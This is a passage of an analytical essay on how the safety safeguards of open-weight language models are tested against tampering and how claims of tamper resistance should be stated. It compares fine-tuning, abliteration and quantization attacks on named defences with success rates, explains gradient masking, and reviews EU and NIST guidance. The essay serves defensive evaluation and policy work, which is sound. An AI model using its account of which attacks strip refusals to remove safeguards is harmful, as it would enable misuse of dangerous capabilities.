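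In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) sketch a flat stretch like this as one way defences might slow an attack. To test whether longer training gets past such defences, they applied six of them to four models and trained each defended model on harmful examples for 3,375 steps at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, raising its StrongREJECT score by an average of 0.372. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models scored within 0.013 of the undefended one after training.

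The flat stretch probably explains only part of this. In most runs, harmfulness began to rise within the first pass over the data, about when it did in the undefended model. Some attacks also damaged the model's general ability. The only defence that kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, VAA on the Zephyr model, had already made the model considerably less capable. Still, a short fine-tuning test can't replace a longer one. Zloczower and colleagues cite a check from earlier security research, which is to double the number of attack steps and see whether success increases.

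### Gradient masking

That earlier research concerned image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing the pixels very slightly, and usually finds the change by following the gradient of the classifier's error. Some defences only made the gradient useless for this search, which researchers call gradient masking. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes the apparent improvement as superficial, because successful changes still exist and are just harder to find.

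Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They developed attacks to get around each of three types of obfuscation, defined in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). A defence can make the gradient missing or incorrect, for example with a step that has no derivative. It can add randomness, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. Or it can feed a network's output back in many times, which makes the gradient vanish or explode.

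A common warning sign of a misleading gradient is that an attack without access to the model's gradients succeeds where one with access fails, since more information should make an attack stronger. But the absence of warning signs is weak evidence that the gradient is reliable. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the standard list of five signs misses some cases.

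SEAM shows the same warning sign. Its developers reported strong resistance to fine-tuning, which follows gradients, but abliteration, which doesn't use gradients, raised the share of AdvBench requests it answered from 0% to 96%. The edit that Kuo and colleagues made would fit in a small LoRA adapter, so fine-tuning could have produced the same harmful weights, but training on harmful examples produces different ones.

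SEAM leaves the gradient in place but makes following it ruin the model, so it doesn't strictly mask the gradient. TAR is closer to classic gradient masking, since some attacks on it failed when huge early gradients damaged the model. The contrast for SEAM also depends on its developers' figures, because fine-tuning worked nearly as well on Kuo and colleagues' own copy of SEAM as on the undefended model. But as with image classifiers, a failed gradient search doesn't show that no attack would succeed.

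One recent defence blocks gradients deliberately. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, add a layer that turns each token's vector h, written as a row, into

(hWhᵀ)h

where W is a fixed matrix chosen so that hW is close to zero for harmful text. Every term in the layer's gradient contains hW or hWᵀ, so harmful examples send almost no training signal back to the earlier layers. A second module reverses the layer's effect on the output, so the model behaves as it did before.

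Huang and colleagues assume that the developer can lock these two parts, and they exclude attackers who delete, bypass or retrain them. Within those limits, their defence kept the success of harmful fine-tuning close to its level before release. In an ordinary open-weight release, nothing is locked, so an attacker can delete both parts. This should leave the original model with its gradients intact, so a fine-tuning test that left both parts in place would be a very poor measure of what an attacker could do.

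### Which substitutions does the evidence allow?

Two experiments from 2026 compared fine-tuning with abliteration on the same defended models. Kuo and colleagues ran the first on Llama-3.1-8B and reported success rates on BeaverTails. Vaccine trains a model to keep refusing while its activations are disturbed.

| Defence | Trained to resist | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.6% | 99.0% |
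| Vaccine | Fine-tuning | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| TAR | Fine-tuning | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| SEAM | Fine-tuning | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| ART | Abliteration | 76.8% | 65.0% |

Some protection against fine-tuning carried over to abliteration. Vaccine cut both success rates by about 20 points, and TAR cut them by 26 and 16 points. ART's protection against abliteration did not carry over to fine-tuning. Against all three fine-tuning defences, abliteration still succeeded more often than fine-tuning, so a tester who ran only fine-tuning would have underestimated the danger.

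Brugere and colleagues found the opposite order on a 1-billion-parameter Llama with seven defences, at least three of them designed against abliteration. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, every defended model had a harm score between 0.70 and 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the undefended one. The worst abliteration attack gave scores from 0.004 to 0.70. Here fine-tuning was a safe upper limit, and abliteration would have been a very poor stand-in for it. They left fine-tuning out of their main comparison partly because it didn't distinguish between the defences. That makes sense for ranking them, but it also means that all seven failed against fine-tuning.

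The two experiments suggest that an attack is least reliable as a stand-in when the developer has trained the model against it. Training lowers that attack's success rate but may leave the others almost unchanged, in which case its success rate no longer predicts theirs, even if it did before. This is also a reason for caution about Che and colleagues' 64 out of 65, since most of their unlearning methods were not designed to resist fine-tuning.

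Even closely related attacks can produce different harm scores. Brugere and colleagues ran two attacks that start from the same estimate of the refusal direction. One removes the direction, and the other also adds back a fixed offset. Averaged over the base models, latent adversarial training had a harm score of 0.44 under the first attack and 0.04 under the second. For ART, the strength ranking of the five attacks varied so much between base models that it was indistinguishable from chance, so a tester couldn't assume that the worst attack on one model would be the worst on another.

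Fine-tuning attacks produce more similar results once testers have tuned them. Across the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average harm score was 0.81 for LoRA, 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.84 for the strongest form of jailbreak-tuning. LoRA and full fine-tuning still aren't interchangeable, as TAR's weakness to LoRA shows.

There is little direct evidence on quantization. RMU's accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose to 57% under Che and colleagues' best tampering attack, but it stayed near chance after 4-bit quantization in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*. A model's weakness to fine-tuning therefore poorly predicts its weakness to quantization, although fine-tuning may still be the more severe test.

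| Attack the tester runs | Attack it would replace | Does the evidence support this? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a direction with a hook at every layer | The matching weight edit | Yes, where the two are mathematically equivalent |
| Short fine-tuning on relevant data | Prompts, for an unlearned model | As a rough upper limit |
| Pruning or harmless fine-tuning | New prompts, for ranking unlearned models | Somewhat, on one base model |
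| Short fine-tuning | Longer fine-tuning | No |
| Fine-tuning | Abliteration | Not if the defence targets fine-tuning |
| Abliteration | Fine-tuning | No |
| Fine-tuning | Decoding or tokenizer changes | Untested |

These substitutions matter only when a safeguard survives, because one successful attack is enough to show that someone can remove it.

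## What should a claim of tamper resistance state?

The TL-15 rating for safes, which Qi and colleagues use as a comparison, specifies who attacked the safe, with what tools, and that it held for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover better tools or longer attacks. A claim like "Our 8B model resists tampering" doesn't state what the attacker changed, how hard they tried, or what would have counted as success.

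A claim that a model resists all tampering would need tests of every weight change an adversary might use. Nobody can run all those tests, so in practice only narrow claims can have good evidence.

### Where a model differs from a safe

A claim of tamper resistance should state the attacker's training data, computation, skill and number of attempts. A time limit is of little use for a model, because someone with downloaded weights can work in private and return to the original file after every failure, whereas a burglar has to work where the safe is and may have to leave in a hurry. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, recommends comparing the test team's expertise, resources and time with those of a likely attacker. If the team has less, NIST suggests making its task easier, for example by giving it more access or splitting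 a complex task into parts.

A person who strips a model's safeguard can also publish the modified model for everyone to use, whereas opening one safe leaves all the others shut. Even if they publish only their training settings, the next person can skip the search and needs only one training run. A claim should state the resources needed both to find an attack and to repeat it, because repeating a known attack may take a small fraction of the resources needed to find it.

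The claim must also state the attacker's goal and the abilities the model has to keep, such as knowledge of harmless biology if the attacker wants knowledge of hazardous biology.

A claim of tamper resistance should state both what an attacker is assumed to have access to and which attacks the testers tried. Readers should judge the safeguard by the attacks tried. Hossain and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who has full access to weights and internal representations and can use any modification strategy, but their published results cover nine attacks, none of which removes the refusal direction.

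The number of attempts matters because failed attacks are weak evidence when there are few of them. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that the failures leave plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After five failed attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds could still be 45%, and after 40 it could be 7%. At 7%, an attacker needs about 14 attempts on average to succeed. The same formula applies to the worst score found in testing: if 40 random attempts reach at most 38% accuracy, up to 7% of further attempts could plausibly score higher. This assumes that attackers draw their settings from the same range as the testers, which a clever attacker won't do.

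In their checklist for testers, Qi and colleagues therefore recommend more than repeating tests with different random seeds. They also recommend running attacks with widely used software rather than home-made code, checking for side effects on other abilities and safeguards, and using "adaptive" attacks, designed to break the particular defence.

Even a good test leaves a gap between what the testers managed and what attackers will manage later. Che and colleagues point out that engineers design buildings to withstand several times the load they expect. NIST similarly suggests a "margin of safety" to allow for what attackers learn after release, with a larger margin where the harm is more severe or less certain. Because attacks get cheaper, a claim should at least include a date.

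### A worked claim

Suppose that the 8B model's safeguard is filtering, and that its developer wants to claim that the model is hard to teach hazardous biology. With invented results, the claim might read:

> We filtered hazardous biology out of our 8B model's pretraining data. In November 2026, two engineers experienced in fine-tuning tried to teach it that biology. They made 80 attempts, each with up to 300 million tokens of public research papers and about $60 of computing, or $4,800 in all. We counted every saved copy that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on harmless biology. The highest score among these copies on WMDP-Bio was 38%. Guessing gives 25%, and an unfiltered model of the same size scores 60%. We make no claim about longer training, or about the changes we list as excluded.

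The $60 figure assumes the usual six operations per parameter per token. Training 8 billion parameters on 300 million tokens therefore takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. One processor can do that in about 11 hours, at roughly $5 an hour.

The claim no longer contains the word "resists". Readers may disagree about whether a rise to 38% is acceptable, but they know what happened. The developer would publish the claim with a table of the other things that a person with the weights can change.

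| Change | Status | Test or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all the weights | Tested | 40 attempts, some starting from rescaled attention weights |
| Adapters | Tested | 40 attempts with LoRA, without merging |
| Pruning, and removing directions from the weights | Tested | Both are cheap to run |
| Hooks that remove a direction at every layer | Argued from the weight edit | The outputs are the same |
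| Hooks that respond to the input | Excluded | Not tested |
| Quantization | Tested | Popular 8-bit and 4-bit formats |
| Merging | Argued from fine-tuning | A related model could only have learned the biology after release |
| Extra vectors attached to the request | Tested | One set of vectors for all questions |
| System prompt and chat template | Tested | Several prompts, with and without the template and start marker |
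| Prefilled answers | Tested | On questions that need a written answer |
| Temperature, truncation and repeated sampling | Argued from the prompt tests | None of them changes which option the model ranks first |
| Guidance from a second model | Excluded | The second model could supply the biology |
| Tokenizer | Excluded | Unusual splits not tested; a new vocabulary would need more training |
| Documents and search tools | Excluded | Filtering doesn't stop a model from using text that a user supplies |

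Each argued entry depends on another test and on an assumption that readers can check. The merging entry holds only if the developer has never released an unfiltered version of the same model. The sampling entry holds because a user needs to know which multiple-choice option is right, and drawing a hundred answers doesn't tell them.

The table gives a reason for each exclusion because the reasons differ. Documents are a known weakness, since the safeguard was not expected to stop them, but its resistance to unusual token splits is unknown. A developer who writes "out of scope" for both hides this difference.

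If the claim concerned refusals, the rows on removing directions, prefilling and repeated sampling would probably determine whether it holds, and many current models would do badly on them. If someone has already tested one of these attacks and it worked, the developer should write "tested, and the attack works" with the success rate, rather than mark the row "excluded".

### What developers report

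Most developers of open-weight models publish no claim of tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular model from each of ten organisations. These were the organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, as of 15 October 2025, among those that had released a foundation model in 2025.

| Subject | Models whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Filtering or curating data for safety | 6 of 10 |
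| Training to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Tests under tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies and their origins | 0 of 10 |

To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. They also looked at well-known image and video generators used for deepfakes and found no mention of tampering tests.

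The survey counted mentions and didn't judge quality. A developer may have run tests without publishing them, and one model per organisation is a small sample. But the survey found no mentions of tamper-resistant training, which shows that the disputed claims come from academic papers on new defences. The companies whose models people download had mostly said nothing about the subject. Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

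Expectations have risen since. GLM-4.5, from Z.AI, was one of four models in the top ten with no mention of any of the five subjects. By 2026 Z.AI had helped Tse and colleagues write their framework, which requires adversarial fine-tuning tests. The UK AI Security Institute also calls such tests crucial. It rates data curation and full-access audits, which let auditors examine the model itself and not just its answers, as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risks. The Institute has written an example checklist that developers could use to summarise how they managed the risks of a release.

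### How official texts treat modification

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, but it doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) says this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models). Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

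If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms the one-third figure and adds that most fine-tuning falls below it. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They give 2 August 2026 as the date from which it can impose fines.

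The Commission chose a relative threshold because the computation for training grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data. For fine-tuning that updates a model of unchanged size, the parameters cancel:

modification / original ≈ (6 × N × D_new) / (6 × N × D_old) = D_new / D_old

N is the number of parameters, and D_new and D_old are the numbers of tokens used for the modification and for the original training. If the 8B model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train it on 3.3 trillion more to reach the threshold. Each attempt in the worked claim used 300 million tokens, or 0.003% of the original amount.

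Edits that need no training are even further below it. Suppose an attacker tries 96 abliteration edits and has each edited model write 200 tokens in answer to 100 requests. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the search takes

96 × 100 × 200 × 2 × 8 billion ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ operations

The threshold for this model would be 1.6 × 10²³, about five million times as much. It is unclear whether a search like this would count as training computation. Prefilling and a changed decoding rule involve no training, so a threshold on training computation could not apply to them.

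The Commission's threshold is meant to decide who has to write documentation, and the Commission doesn't want everyone who trains an adapter to take on a provider's duties. But the threshold would be a very bad definition of tampering, because most of the attacks that researchers study fall well below it.

The Commission's underlying test fits the problem better than its threshold does, because removing refusals from a very capable model could change its systemic risk. The threshold is only "indicative", so such a change could make the modifier a provider even below it. The FAQ is stricter, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold.

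In its guidelines, the Commission makes large-scale modifiers responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the modifiers' changes will affect systemic risk. The provider can foresee abliteration, which is well known and takes little effort. By that reasoning, the original provider's risk assessment should cover abliteration, although the Commission doesn't draw this conclusion.

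A developer also cannot use tamper resistance to avoid the stricter rules for models with systemic risk. The Commission does not consider existing or planned mitigations suitable grounds for exempting a model, but it accepts them as part of the risk mitigation that the Act requires. A well-supported claim of tamper resistance would be useful as part of that mitigation.

Draft US guidance from NIST covers models that show dangerous capabilities or "could be easily modified to exhibit" them, even if the developer has added safeguards. This definition accounts for edits that use too little compute to meet a compute threshold, but applying it requires deciding what "easily" means. It also requires at least tens of billions of parameters, which would exclude the 8B model in the example. The draft's list of possible safeguards includes training that makes it harder for later fine-tuning to remove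 protections, but fine-tuning is the only kind of modification the list names. The draft dates from January 2025, and NIST took comments until 15 March that year.

For each exercise by a test team, NIST recommends recording the goal and the team's expertise, resources, level of access and available time. These details cover most of what a buyer learns from a safe's rating. A developer who also recorded the utility constraint, the worst result and a list of untested changes would have nearly everything in the worked claim.

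### Testing in tiers

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* proposes tests at three levels before release: prompts, internal representations and weights.

Running the tests in that order can save a lot of computation. The search over 96 edits takes about one five-hundredth of the operations of a single fine-tuning attempt, though the gap in running time would be smaller, because generating text uses processors less efficiently than training does. A developer who wants to make a broad claim about refusals can start with prefilling and abliteration. If either works, the broad claim fails before the developer has done 80 training runs.

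Passing at one level is weak evidence about the others, so Kuo and colleagues want testers to run attacks that need no gradients alongside fine-tuning. Developers who stop testing at the first success also need to say so, because the model's resistance at the untested levels is unknown.

The three levels don't cover everything in the table above. Quantization belongs with the weights and the chat template with prompts, but decoding rules and guidance from a second model fit none of the levels well. Removing a direction fits two levels, because it can be done with a hook or by editing the weights. The levels are useful for planning tests, but a claim should name the individual changes.

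### Too wide or too narrow

A claim can list every component of the threat surface without committing the developer to withstand changes to all of them. The worked claim, for example, lists fourteen kinds of change and excludes four of them. If developers had to pass every test, every claim might fail, because enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. Developers would then have nothing to report and little reason to improve.

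Safeguards that hold only under weaker assumptions can still be useful. Qi and colleagues give the example of a safeguard that survives fine-tuning on harmless data, which would help a company even if an expert could remove it in an hour. The claim has to say that the safeguard is meant to withstand fine-tuning on harmless data, not removal by an expert.

A list of untested changes might also help attackers choose where to start. NIST advises developers to share as much about their safeguards as they can without making them ineffective. For open-weight models the risk seems small, since the main attacks are already public and an attacker can try those that need little compute in an afternoon. The list is more useful to someone who wants to build a product on the model than to an attacker.

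A harder objection to answer is that narrow claims mislead people who read only the headline. The TAR paper has "Tamper-Resistant Safeguards" in its title, but it tests only fine-tuning and reports that LoRA got past the safeguards. A specialist could find both limits in the paper, but a policymaker with ten minutes probably couldn't. Such readers matter because, as Qi and colleagues note, some legal opinions would hold developers liable for failing to protect models against easy fine-tuning.

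Developers could include the limits of their testing in the headline claim, as safe ratings do. The "15" in "TL-15" is the time limit in minutes, so anyone who repeats the rating also repeats the limit. "Resists fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology" is clumsier than "tamper-resistant", but someone who reads only the headline still learns what kind of attack the developer tested and roughly how large it was.
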